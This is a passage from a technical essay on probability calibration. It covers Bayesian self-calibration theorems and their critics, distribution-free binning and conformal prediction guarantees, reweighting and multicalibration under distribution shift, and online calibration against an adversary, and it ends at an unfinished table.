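In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) tries to define an individual's risk starting from the individual instead of the group. This gives the risk essentially one value for a given body of information, but usually nobody can compute that value. In *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, Tsyplakov (2011) gives an example of how much the information matters. A simple but highly tangled formula, plus a little noise, produces each number in a series from the one before. The usual tests cannot distinguish the series from pure noise, so a forecaster who announces the same bell curve every time appears well calibrated.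 Someone who knew the formula could predict each number far more closely.

The problem is less serious when models make many predictions. Suppose one model gives a large group of patients a 30% risk and another gives them 60%. At least one model must be wrong by 15 points or more on average, and the patients' outcomes will show which. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes earlier tests that use such disagreements to distinguish a forecaster who knows the true probabilities from one who does not. A statistician can correct whichever model is off and repeat the comparison until the two models agree closely on most cases.

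This doesn't settle Alfred's case, because the method needs many cases from one distribution and there is only one Alfred. It doesn't help with x\* either, because the method produces agreement only on most cases from that distribution. Two models could still give the same wrong probability for an input unlike any of those cases.

### Why a Bayesian must expect to be calibrated

Perhaps the forecaster could supply the missing distribution. Bayesians start with a probability distribution over everything they might observe and update it as evidence comes in. They call these beliefs coherent if they obey the laws of probability. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run.

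On each day i, the forecaster announces f_i, the probability of rain under Π given everything known so far, and then learns Y_i, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A tester selects some of the days, using any method that relies only on what is known before the outcome. The tester might select all days with a forecast near 30%, or every day that follows a wet one. Dawid's theorem states that if the tester keeps selecting days forever, then with probability 1 under Π,

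(share of selected days with rain) − (average forecast on selected days) → 0.

The proof has three steps.

1. Given the past, the expected value of the gap Y_i − f_i is zero under Π, because f_i is by definition the forecaster's expected value for Y_i.
2. Divide the gap on the nth selected day by n and add up the results. The running total has no expected drift, which makes it what mathematicians call a martingale. A yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 1/4, so the nth term adds at most 1/(4n²), and the variance of the total never exceeds π²/24.
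3. A martingale with bounded variance converges to a finite limit. By a standard result, Kronecker's lemma, the plain average of the gaps must then shrink to zero.

The probability in the theorem is the forecaster's own, Π, so the calibration it offers still depends on an assumption about the world. In Dawid's example, a forecaster announces a median for each day's maximum temperature, and over many days 80% of the temperatures turn out higher than the median. Under Π, the days above and below the median are like independent tosses of a fair coin. The forecaster must therefore regard the record as a freak result and remain certain that future medians will be too low only half the time. Correcting the forecasts in light of the record would be incoherent.

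This result troubled Dawid, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated and a sensible person should not give a real possibility a probability of zero. "My confidence in the universal applicability of the theory of coherence is shaken", Dawid wrote. Dawid recommended that forecasters treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would treat statistical software, and revise them if the record is bad, although nothing guarantees that the revised forecasts will do better. Dawid thought it unlikely but possible that some coherent distribution could properly account for its own record. Oakes (1985) proved that no such distribution exists.

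Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's article, finds the theorem less troubling. Coherence requires only that beliefs fit together, so someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered one is coherent. Kadane adds that nobody could write down a full Π, which would have to anticipate every future discovery in meteorology and how much each would matter. That is a good reason not to blame real forecasters for failing to be ideal Bayesians, but it also means that coherence does not protect a user. Dawid shows that, under some mild conditions, the forecasts will be calibrated if Π is built from a family of models that contains the true one, but a user has to trust that the family does contain it.

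The theorem also requires feedback, which a deployed model often lacks. Without feedback, according to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated on a set of exchangeable events if and only if the forecaster regards the events as independent.

A Bayesian who can't tell whether the label depends on the tank or on the light, and considers the two rules equally likely, will give "Soviet" a 50% chance on each of a hundred photographs of Soviet tanks under cloud. The photographs are not independent for this Bayesian, who knows that the label will be right for all of them or for none. A coherent system without feedback can therefore be certain that its probabilities will be 50 percentage points off on a given batch. In a sense it knows that it does not know, although no single probability it states expresses this.

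### Belot's complaint and the replies

The philosopher Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, argues that Dawid's theorem counts against Bayesianism as an account of rationality. Belot imagines a forecaster who gives a probability of snow each day and then learns whether it snowed. The standard of calibration is very weak, requiring only that the average gap between forecast and outcome shrink to zero separately for days with a forecast of at least 50% and for days with a lower forecast.

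Earlier work had shown that every forecasting system fails on some sequence of weather, even by this standard. Belot proves that, in one mathematical sense, each system fails on almost every sequence. The proof uses a game in which two players take turns extending a sequence of snowy and snowless days, each adding as many days as they like. The second player adds snow when the forecast is below 50% and no snow when it is 50% or more, until the average gap on one of these two kinds of day exceeds 25 points. The second player can do this on every turn, whatever the first player adds, so the gaps never settle to zero. Because the second player has this winning strategy, the set of sequences on which the forecaster stays calibrated is what topologists call meagre, meaning negligibly small.

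Every Bayesian forecaster therefore fails on typical sequences, yet by Dawid's theorem each must be certain of succeeding. Even a forecaster who sees that their prior (the probabilities held before any evidence) would fail on a vast range of sequences must assign failure a probability of zero. Belot calls this arrogance and objects that the theory requires it.

Whether a set of sequences counts as typical depends on how one measures its size. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated on exactly those sequences in which half the days are snowy in the long run. The set of such sequences is negligible by Belot's topological standard, but has probability 1 if a fair coin decides the weather. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) accepts that the two standards can conflict, and prefers the topological one because spaces of hypotheses usually have no natural probability measure. The same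 difficulty arises with lists of propositions, and it weakens Belot's claim too. A result about topologically typical sequences does not show that forecasters will often be miscalibrated on real weather or real questions.

A Bayesian might instead dismiss the troublesome sequences as far-fetched sceptical scenarios, like the possibility that life is a dream. Belot answers that they are ordinary hypotheses about which data will appear. Bayesians can also reject countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. They can then give failure a positive probability, at least for the related theorems about convergence to the truth. Dawid assumed the rule but doubted that dropping it would change the general conclusion about calibration.

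*The calibration question* (1984) gives the subjectivist reply that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event. It proposes a different definition of calibration, under which every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated. This removes the conflict, but it would also make the person who is sure of rain on odd-numbered days well calibrated, so it can't help anyone decide whether to trust a forecast.

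Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts that the argument works against Bayesians who give every proposition an exact probability, but argues that it does not carry over neatly to those who allow imprecise probabilities, such as "between 20% and 70%". An imprecise forecaster could honestly respond to x\* with the range from 0% to 100%, which contains the true value under both rule A and rule B but gives the user no information about the answer.

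### How far abstention escapes the proof

The best reply to the critics is that a system can abstain, which is close to giving a range from 0% to 100%. The two-rule proof works because the forecaster has to commit to a number, so a system that abstains on x\* makes no error under either rule. Abstaining gives no probability, but the warning it provides may be enough.

The reply alone proves very little, since a system that always abstains would also satisfy it. Limiting abstention on cases like the training data rules out such a system. This limit depends on a distribution, but only to measure how useful the system is, and the guarantee about errors can still cover every input.

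The two rules also set a minimum rate of abstention. Suppose the system's probability of error on x\* must be at most ε, whichever rule is true. It can then answer "yes" with probability at most ε, because rule B may be true, and "no" with probability at most ε, because rule A may be true. So it must abstain with probability at least 1 − 2ε. If ε is 1%, it must abstain on x\* at least 98% of the time.

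Abstaining is the right behaviour for a cloudy Soviet tank. But if every possible rule is allowed, then for any input outside the training set there are two rules that agree on all the training cases and disagree about that input. The system would have to abstain at least 98% of the time on every photograph it had not seen, including another sunny picture of a Soviet tank. If exact inputs never repeat, the system would also exceed the limit on abstention.

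A useful system therefore has to rule out most conceivable rules before it sees any data. If it rules out too few, it will abstain on ordinary cases, and if it rules out the true one, it may answer confidently and be wrong. For example, if a tank classifier considered only rules based on brightness, those rules would all agree that a dark picture of a Soviet tank showed an American one, and the classifier would label it American instead of abstaining.

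## Guarantees for an unknown distribution that stays fixed or shifts in a known way

Statisticians who develop distribution-free methods do not exclude any rules in advance. They assume only that the calibration and test cases come from the same distribution, or from two distributions with a known relation. This lets them prove a good deal about how a model will do on average, but almost nothing about how it will do on a single input. Much of the theory is about how far guarantees can be extended from the average towards the individual case.

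### Calibration within a margin of error

Gupta and colleagues start with a trained model that gives every input a score between 0 and 1, which may be good or bad. A calibration method then turns these scores into better probabilities using n fresh cases with their true answers, drawn from the same unknown distribution P as the test case.

Even here, perfect calibration is out of reach. The simplest calibrated forecast is the base rate, and a finite sample reveals even that only approximately. Gupta and colleagues therefore allow a margin of error ε and a failure probability α. They call a predictor f (ε, α)-calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − α,

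|E[Y | f(X)] − f(X)| ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the stated probability must be within five percentage points of the true frequency at least 90% of the time. A distribution-free method must do this for every distribution P and every starting model.

The 90% covers both the choice of test case and the random draw of the calibration sample, so the guarantee can hold even when some forecasts miss by more than the margin. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, give the example of a predictor that predicts 20% for nine tenths of cases and 80% for the rest. The event happens in 30% of the first group and 60% of the second. The forecast is therefore off by 10 points in 90% of cases, which satisfies the definition with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, but every forecast of 80% is off by 20 points. They also study a stricter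 condition, which requires the margin to hold for all the stated probabilities at once.

A calibration guarantee is equivalent to a confidence interval, so close calibration is possible exactly when short intervals are. If the forecast f is within ε of the true frequency with 90% probability, then the interval from f − ε to f + ε contains that frequency with 90% probability. Conversely, if each score has an interval that contains the true frequency 90% of the time, then the interval's midpoint is a forecast calibrated to within half the width of the widest interval.

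### Why temperature scaling has no guarantee

Most models output continuous scores, so two inputs almost never get the same score. Gupta and colleagues proved that for such scores, distribution-free intervals cannot shrink, however much calibration data there is. Their proof compares two possible data-generating processes that a statistician cannot tell apart.

In one world, a fair coin toss decides every answer, whatever the score. In the other, there is a fixed list of a billion cases, each with its own score and an answer settled beforehand by a fair coin toss, and every draw picks a case from the list at random. A sample of 1,000 calibration cases has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including any case twice. Without a repeat, the data look the same as in the first world.

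In the world with the list, only one case has any given score, so the true frequency at that score is that case's answer, 0 or 1. A valid 90% interval must therefore contain the test case's answer at least 90% of the time. Since the method can't distinguish the two worlds, its intervals must contain the answer about as often in the world of coin tosses (the difference vanishes as the list gets longer). The true frequency in that world is 0.5, and the interval must contain that at least 90% of the time too. So at least 80% of the time it contains both 0.5 and either 0 or 1, which makes it at least 0.5 wide. Its average width is then at least 0.4, or 0.5 − α for an interval with coverage 1 − α.

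Platt scaling passes scores through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters. Like temperature scaling, it never turns two different scores into the same probability, so the new scores are as continuous as the old ones and the same limit applies. A margin of ε on each side makes an interval 2ε wide, so at 90% confidence neither method can guarantee a margin below 20 percentage points for every distribution.

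The good results that Guo and colleagues got on real images are consistent with the proof. Temperature scaling works when the true frequencies roughly follow a curve it can fit, as they do on many data sets, but it has no guarantee on the rest. Rounding to standard 32-bit numbers doesn't provide one either, because there are about a billion such numbers between 0 and 1, and nobody has enough calibration cases to check the frequency at each.

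How much this matters also depends on how error is measured. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes a more lenient measure, the distance to calibration, which is the average difference between a predictor and the nearest perfectly calibrated one. The forecasts of 49.999% and 50.001% that have a calibration error of nearly one half are at a distance of almost zero, because they differ by only 0.001 percentage points from a constant forecast of 50%, which is perfectly calibrated. With enough data, a statistician can certify that a model with continuous outputs has a small distance to calibration, whatever the distribution. This is probably the more sensible standard for most decisions, since treating 50.001% as 50% does little harm. The impossibility result is more worrying for users who need the frequency to be right at each probability the model outputs.

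### Why binning has one

Binning avoids the problem by giving many cases the same probability on purpose. The method divides the scores into B bins and replaces every score by the share of positive outcomes among the calibration cases in its bin. Gupta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − α, every bin's share is within

√(2V ln(3B/α) / N) + 3 ln(3B/α) / N

of the true frequency for that bin. N is the number of calibration cases in the bin. V is the variance of their outcomes, which is 0.25 if half are positive and close to zero if nearly all are the same.

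With ten bins and α = 0.1, ln(3B/α) is ln 300, or about 5.70. If a bin contains 1,000 cases and half are positive, the first term is √(0.5 × 5.70 / 1,000) = 0.053 and the second is 3 × 5.70 / 1,000 = 0.017, so the margin is about 7 percentage points. The same calculation gives the other margins below.

| Calibration cases in the bin | Margin if half are positive | Margin if 1% are positive |
|---|---|---|
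| 100 | ±34 points | ±20 points |
| 1,000 | ±7 points | ±3 points |
| 10,000 | ±2 points | ±0.5 points |

With 100 cases per bin, the guarantee is close to worthless. But the average error across bins is easier to control than the error in the worst bin. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, the expected calibration error after binning is on average at most √(B/(2n)) for B bins and n calibration cases. With ten bins and 10,000 cases in total, that is 2.2 percentage points.

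Because a nearly empty bin spoils the guarantee, developers often place the edges so that every bin gets the same number of cases. Gupta and colleagues set aside some of the calibration data to place the edges and used the rest to estimate the frequency in each bin. Gupta and Ramdas calculated that, with ten bins, this guarantee needs about 17,500 cases to get within 10 points with 90% probability, far more than the method seemed to need in practice. They then showed that splitting the data is unnecessary. Once the median score is known, the scores below it behave like independent draws from the lower half of the distribution, so using the data to place an edge at the median does not bias the estimates on either side. On a data set of credit defaults with 1,000 calibration cases, the version that split the data came within five points of the observed frequency for about 63% of test cases,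 compared with about 79% for the version that used all the data for both steps.

The drawback of binning is that every case in a bin gets the same forecast. A single bin needs the least data but gives only the base rate. Gupta and colleagues recommend some form of binning as the last step, possibly after a method such as Platt scaling.

Another method with a distribution-free guarantee, the Venn–Abers predictor, outputs two probabilities instead of one. It adds the new case to the calibration data and fits a rising step function twice, once with the case labelled "no" and once with it labelled "yes". One of these labels must be correct, so one of the two probabilities comes from the right data, although the user doesn't know which. If many calibration cases have similar scores, the extra label hardly matters and the two probabilities are close together. They can be far apart if few do, which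 gives the user some sign that there is little evidence. But the gap depends on how unusual the score is, so it can be small for an unusual input with an ordinary score.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a probability, and it places no restriction on the model's scores. In its simplest form, split conformal prediction, the procedure is as follows:

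1. Train a model on one part of the data.
2. For each of n other cases, calculate a number that is larger the worse the true answer fits the model's prediction. For a numerical forecast, this can be the size of the error.
3. Sort these numbers from smallest to largest and find the one in position k, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, output every answer that would have a misfit of at most q.

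Suppose a model predicts each day's maximum temperature, and on nine calibration days it was off by 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.4 and 5.0 degrees. For 80% coverage, α is 0.2 and k is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The eighth smallest error is 2.4 degrees, so if the model predicts 17 °C for tomorrow, the method outputs the range from 14.6 to 19.4 °C.

The proof is a counting argument. If tomorrow is exchangeable with the nine calibration days, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors, ignoring ties. The range contains the true temperature if tomorrow's error is among the eight smallest, which has a probability of 80%. This holds however good or bad the model is. A bad model makes large errors, so q is large and the range is wide, but coverage is still 80%. If there are too few calibration cases, k is greater than n and the method has to output every possible answer. For 90%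 coverage, this happens with eight cases or fewer.

For a classifier, the misfit of a label can be defined as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave that label. The output may be one label, several or none. A tank classifier that returned both "Soviet" and "American" would in effect be abstaining.

The 80% in the example is an average over calibration sets and over test cases, and either average can mislead a user. A developer has only one calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that, with independent draws and no ties, the coverage from a particular set follows a beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). With nine calibration days, the developer has a 7% chance of getting a q so small that the ranges contain the true temperature on fewer than 60% of future days. More data reduces this risk. With 999 cases and a target of 90%, the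 coverage typically differs from the target by about one percentage point.

The errors may also cluster, and more data does not solve this. A method with 90% coverage overall can miss every time for a group that makes up a tenth of the cases.

### Why no method can cover every input

It would be much better to have 90% coverage at each input separately:

P(Y is in the set | X = x) ≥ 90% for every x.

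Such a method would also keep its coverage under any covariate shift, because the coverage on a new mixture of inputs is an average of the coverages at single inputs. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, and later Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues, proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage at every single input without assumptions when inputs vary continuously. A useless method can, by ignoring the data and outputting all possible answers 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that no method with this guarantee does better.

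Let P be any distribution, x any input and y any answer, however absurd. For the temperature model, x might be an exact set of weather readings and y might be 400 °C. A very slightly different distribution produces the pair (x, y) in one draw in a billion and otherwise draws from P.

1. Under the changed distribution, the exact input x comes up only as part of this pair, since a continuous distribution gives any exact value probability zero. The true answer at x is therefore always 400 °C.
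2. A method with 90% coverage at every input must then include 400 °C in its set for x at least 90% of the time.
3. A calibration set of 1,000 cases has at most one chance in a million of containing the strange pair. The method will almost always see the same data as it would under P.
4. So under P, too, it must include 400 °C at least 90% of the time, less one in a million. Making the strange pair rarer still removes even that small allowance.

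The same goes for every other temperature, so the range at x must be infinitely wide at least 90% of the time. The proof works for every P with continuous inputs, so no method can give short ranges on well-behaved data and very wide ones only on difficult data. Even when the data look smooth, the method has to allow for a spike at any input.

Weakening the requirement slightly doesn't help much either. Suppose the method need only have 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least 5% of cases, without knowing in advance which group matters. A crude solution is to run ordinary conformal prediction with a target of 99.5%. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, they make up at most a tenth of it. But if prediction errors follow a bell curve, ranges with 99.5% coverage are about 1.7 times as wide as those with 90%. A lower bound proved in the textbook implies that other methods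 can improve on this solution only slightly when the underlying model is good.

If someone defines the groups beforehand, the method can find a separate q for each group, using only that group's calibration cases, and have 90% coverage in every group. If a group has no calibration cases, its q is infinite and the method returns every possible answer, which is the right response to an unfamiliar kind of input. However, the method does this only for groups that were defined in advance.

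### Reweighting for a known shift

All these results assume that the distribution does not change. They can be adapted to a covariate shift if the statistician knows how much more or less common each input has become. The density ratio w(x) measures this change. It is the probability (or density) of input x under the new distribution divided by its probability (or density) under the old one.

The earlier model gives every answer a confidence of 80% but is right on 95% of group A and 65% of group B. When the share of group A falls from 50% to 10%, the ratio is 0.2 for group A and 1.8 for group B. Weighting the old cases by these ratios gives an accuracy of 0.5 × 0.2 × 95% + 0.5 × 1.8 × 65% = 68%, which is the accuracy on the new mixture. The developers can therefore correct the 80% to 68% without labelled cases from the new distribution.

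Gupta and colleagues apply this to binning by replacing the share of positive outcomes in a bin with a weighted share, Σ w(Xᵢ)Yᵢ / Σ w(Xᵢ). If the ratio is known and always lies between two positive numbers L and U, then with probability at least 1 − α the weighted shares are all within

c (U/L)² √(B ln(6B/α) / 2n)

of the true frequencies under the new distribution, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the data.

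If some inputs have become ten times as common and others ten times as rare, U/L is 100 and the factor (U/L)² makes the margin 10,000 times as wide. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of n, restoring its original width would take 100 million times as much data.

The actual loss of data is smaller than the bound implies, because the bound allows for worse than can happen. Consider a bin with 1,000 calibration cases, ten with weight 10 and 990 with weight 0.1. The ten have a total weight of 100 and the rest a total of 99, so about half the estimate depends on ten answers. The usual rule of thumb for the effective size of a weighted sample is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. By that rule, these 1,000 cases are worth about 39 equally weighted ones, so a shift that may not look dramatic can still remove 96% of the effective data. That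 is roughly the largest loss that weights between 0.1 and 10 can cause.

Conformal prediction can use the same weights. It adds up the weights of the calibration cases until they reach 1 − α of the total, instead of counting cases up to position k. The total includes the weight of the test input itself, so a very unusual test input can have so much weight that the calibration cases never reach the target. The method must then return every possible answer. With 999 calibration cases whose weights average 1 and a target of 90%, this happens when the test input has become more than 111 times as common as before. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* extends the method to label shift, in which the frequency of each answer changes but the inputs that go with it stay the same, as when a disease spreads without changing its symptoms.

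In practice, somebody has to estimate the ratio, but because it depends only on the inputs, a sample of unlabelled inputs from the new distribution may be enough. Gupta and colleagues show that if the estimate converges to the true ratio as the data grow, the margin for binning still shrinks to zero. But an estimate can converge only if the ratio is reasonably well behaved, which is an assumption about the distributions. They call the problem "hopeless" when the ratio is unknown and may take any form. Even a perfect estimate would not help with an input that could never have occurred under the old distribution, because its ratio is infinite and there are no old cases to reweight.

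### Preparing for a family of shifts

Reweighting also requires developers to know the new distribution, or at least to have a sample of its inputs, but they often can't know where people will use their model. Multicalibration, a condition researchers first proposed to make algorithms fair to different groups, lets developers prepare for many possible shifts at once.

The developers choose a collection H of functions of the input. A function in H might be 1 for patients over 60 and 0 for everyone else, or it might be a density ratio. In Roth's version, a predictor f is multicalibrated on the old distribution, with error at most α (here a calibration error, not a failure probability), if for every function h in H,

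Σ_v P(f(X) = v) × |E[h(X)(Y − v) | f(X) = v]| ≤ α.

If h is 1 everywhere, the left side is the ordinary calibration error. Other functions weight some inputs more than others, so the gaps between forecasts and outcomes must stay small under every weighting in the collection.

If the density ratio w is one of the functions in H, the calibration error under the new distribution is also at most α. When h = w, the formula weights each input x by its old probability times w(x), which equals its new probability. The left side is then the calibration error under the new distribution, and it is at most α because w is in H. If H contains only an approximation to w, the bound increases by the average absolute difference between the approximation and w under the old distribution.

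The model that gives every answer 80% fails this test on the old data. With weights of 0.2 for group A and 1.8 for group B, its gap is

0.5 × 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.80) + 0.5 × 1.8 × (0.65 − 0.80) = −0.12.

The model will be miscalibrated by the same 12 points after the shift, and the developers can find this gap before the shift happens. A training algorithm for multicalibration finds such gaps, adjusts the forecasts that cause them, and repeats until no weighting in H reveals a large gap. Here it would have to give the groups separate forecasts, about 95% for A and 65% for B. A model that has no gap under two different mixtures of A and B also has none under any other mixture, because any weighting of the two groups is a combination of those two.

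If a model stays calibrated, its users can also check its performance without labels. The separated model has an average confidence of 68% on the new mixture, so users could tell from the questions alone that accuracy had fallen. Roth similarly proves that if the calibration error is small, anyone with unlabelled inputs can estimate the loss from a given policy based on the forecasts.

Kim and colleagues (2022), whose work Roth's chapter mostly follows, call this ability to cope with unknown shifts universal adaptability. *Multi-CATE* (2024), which applies the idea to treatment effects, describes the aim as using one data set to build a predictor that estimates the average outcome with little bias under any shift in a broad class. The usual alternative is propensity reweighting, in which a statistician estimates from the inputs how likely a case is to come from the new distribution and weights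 the old cases accordingly. *HappyMap* (2023) points out that this can't be done during training without a sample from the new distribution. Kim and colleagues proved that a predictor multicalibrated for a class of such weights does about as well as the best weights in the class. If the aim is only to estimate an average, a weaker condition called multiaccuracy is enough. It requires the weighted gaps to be small over all cases together, rather than separately for each stated probability.

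The method also seems to work in practice. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) reports that in experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Ye and Li (2025), multicalibrated predictors did as well as standard reweighting and often better, overall and within subgroups. The theorem gives no reason to expect the same for shifts that are far from everything in H.

Developers can't simply put every possible shift into H. If a group makes up one case in 1,000, a shift to that group alone has a density ratio of 1,000. A calibration set of 10,000 cases contains about ten members of the group, too few to determine the group's success rate. A group missing from the calibration set has zero weight whatever the function.

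The guarantee also covers only covariate shift. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the approach to shifts in which the answers change too, which are common in data tables that leave out important variables. H must then contain functions of both the input and the outcome, including their joint density ratios. To use this extension, the developers of the heart-disease model that went out of date in England would have had to anticipate how risk would change for patients with the same characteristics, which unlabelled data about later patients would not have shown.

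### The tank under cloud

Suppose the Army uses binning to calibrate its tank classifier, which sorts photographs by brightness, and the calibration photographs have the same flaw as the training set. The bin for the lowest scores contains 1,000 dark photographs, all of American tanks, so the forecast for that bin is a 0% chance that the tank is Soviet. Because the outcomes in the bin do not vary, the margin with ten bins and α = 0.1 is only 3 × 5.70 / 1,000, or 1.7 percentage points.

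A photograph of a Soviet tank under cloud falls into this bin. The classifier wrongly gives it a 0% chance of being Soviet, with a margin of 1.7 points, and conformal prediction would return the single label "American". Both theorems still hold, because this photograph was not drawn from the distribution that supplied the calibration set. The guarantees are "distribution-free" only in the sense that the Army didn't need to know that distribution or have a good classifier.

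Reweighting might not reveal the problem. If half of the new photographs are dark, as before, a statistician who compares the old and new photographs only by brightness will estimate a density ratio of about 1 everywhere, so reweighting will change almost nothing.

Conformal prediction would do better with a separate group for each combination of tank shape and weather. The group of Soviet-shaped tanks under cloud would have no calibration cases, so the method would correctly return both labels. But anyone who set up those groups would find two of the four empty, and would then already know what was wrong with the training photographs.

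## Calibration on any sequence of outcomes, given feedback

Suppose an officer inspects each tank after the Army's classifier outputs a probability, and reports which kind it was. With that feedback, a forecaster can become calibrated without any assumption about a distribution. This holds for any sequence of tanks, even if an enemy who has studied the forecaster's program chooses them.

This partly answers the critics who ask which forecasts to count and how much weight to give each, because it counts only the forecasts actually made, each once.

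### The forecasting game

Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^{2/3} Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, set the problem up as a game between a forecaster and an adversary that lasts T rounds. Each round t goes as follows:

1. The forecaster picks a probability p_t.
2. The adversary picks the outcome y_t, which is 1 (rain) or 0 (no rain), without seeing p_t.
3. Each player learns what the other chose.

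The adversary may know the forecaster's algorithm and remembers every earlier round. After T rounds, the total calibration error is

Σ_p |m(p) − p × n(p)|,

where n(p) is the number of rounds in which the forecaster announced p, and m(p) is the number of those in which it rained. If the forecaster said 70% on ten days and it rained on five of them, those days add |5 − 7| = 2 to the total. Dividing the total by T gives the calibration error over the sequence. The forecaster wins if this average shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the adversary does.

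### Why a predictable forecaster loses

A forecaster whose algorithm uses no randomness can't guarantee calibration. The adversary can compute p_t in advance by running the same algorithm on the same history, then make it rain if p_t is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise.

If the forecaster used a value p below 0.5, it rained on all n(p) days with that forecast, so those days add n(p) × (1 − p) to the total, which is more than n(p)/2. If p was 0.5 or higher, it never rained on those days, so they add n(p) × p, which is at least n(p)/2. Summed over all values of p, the total is at least T/2, so the forecaster is off by at least 50 percentage points on average, however long the game lasts.

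*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) used a random version of this weather, in which it rains with probability 80% after a forecast of 30%, and with probability 40% after a forecast of 60%. Dawid gave the simpler rule above in a comment on Oakes's note. Anyone else with a copy of the forecaster's program can easily predict this weather by running the program and betting against its forecast.

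### Hedging between neighbouring forecasts

The adversary's trick requires knowing the forecast in advance. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomises can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies on any sequence. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, Foster and Vohra had written up the result by 1991, but several journals rejected it without review on the grounds that it "cannot be true".

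Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 49% and 51%. The adversary wants rain after every 49% and a dry day after every 51%, but must choose the weather before the toss, so about half the rainy days will get each forecast. If it rains on half of all days, both forecasts are nearly right. If it rains more often than that, the forecaster notices and raises its forecasts.

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, turn this into a very simple procedure. The forecaster uses only the values 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1, and keeps a running gap for each value x:

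G(x) = (rainy days among those with forecast x) − x × n(x).

A positive gap means that it rained more often than the forecaster said. Each day, the forecaster does the following:

1. If some value has a gap of exactly zero, announce it.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring values such that the lower one has a positive gap and the higher one a negative gap.
3. Choose between them at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps.

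Step 2 always works because a forecast of 0% can't have overstated the amount of rain, and a forecast of 100% can't have understated it. If neither gap is zero, the gap is positive at 0% and negative at 100%, so the sign must change somewhere in between.

For example, suppose the forecaster works in steps of 10 points and no gap is zero. It has announced 40% on 20 days, of which 11 were rainy instead of the expected 8, so the gap is +3. It has announced 50% on 30 days, of which 14 were rainy instead of the expected 15, so the gap is −1. Today it says 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. Rain would widen the gap at 40% but narrow the gap at 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite. The sum of the squared gaps rises by an average of 0.43 if it rains and 0.38 if it doesn't. If the forecaster had said 40% without randomizing and it had rained, the sum would have risen by almost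 4.

If the gaps grew in proportion to the number of days, the sum of their squares would grow like T². Hedging keeps the sum to a small fraction of that, and a finer grid makes the fraction smaller. A variant that uses the average gap per day instead of the total gap reduces the long-run error to 1/(2N), half the distance between neighbouring forecasts.

In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) study an alternative to randomising, in which the forecaster announces a narrow interval instead of a single number.

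### How fast the error can shrink

Hart's proof that calibrated forecasts exist specifies how many rounds are enough to reach a given calibration error. Suppose first that the forecaster knew the adversary's strategy, and therefore each day's chance of rain. It could announce that chance, rounded to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. Rounding would add at most 1/(2N) to the calibration error, and random variation in the outcomes would add at most ½√(N/T) on average after T rounds. With T = N³, the two bounds add up to 1/N.

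The forecaster doesn't know the adversary's strategy. But the game is finite and both players may randomise, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. If the forecaster could keep the expected error to at most 1/N against any strategy it knew in advance, then it has a single strategy that does so against all of them.

Reducing the average error to 10 points therefore takes 1,000 rounds, to 5 points 8,000, and to 1 point a million. At one forecast a day, that is about 3, 22 and 2,700 years.

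Multiplying 1/N by T gives a total error of T^(2/3), the same rate Foster and Vohra had reached earlier. A finer grid reduces the rounding error but leaves fewer forecasts at each value, so chance matters more at each value. Nobody improved on this rate for over two decades, until Dagan and colleagues proved that the exponent can be lower than 2/3, though they did not say by how much.

Their forecaster reduces its calibration error by offsetting earlier errors with later ones. If it has rained too often on days with a forecast of 40%, the forecaster can wait for a day when the chance of rain is below 40% and announce 40% anyway. The adversary tries to set the chances of rain so that the forecaster gets few such opportunities. Dagan and colleagues reduced this contest to a game on a row of cells, in which plus and minus signs represent leftover errors and a move in one cell lets a player erase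 some of the signs on either side.

In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3 in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^{2/3}*. They show that if a player can hold the number of signs to order n^α t^β on n cells after t rounds, then some forecaster has a total calibration error of order T^((2+ε)/(3+2ε)), where ε = 1 − α − β. The exponent is 2/3 when ε = 0. Their strategy achieves ε ≈ 0.034, which gives T^0.662942288.

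The adversary can also force some error. Independent tosses of a fair coin produce a total error of order T^0.5 by chance. Qiao and Valiant raised this lower bound to T^0.528 in 2021, and Dagan and colleagues raised it to T^0.54389. Their adversary draws the whole sequence of outcomes before the game starts, so even outcomes that don't depend on the forecasts, such as the weather, can cause that much error. The table shows the totals these rates give after a million rounds, ignoring constant factors.

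| Result | Total error | Error per forecast after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
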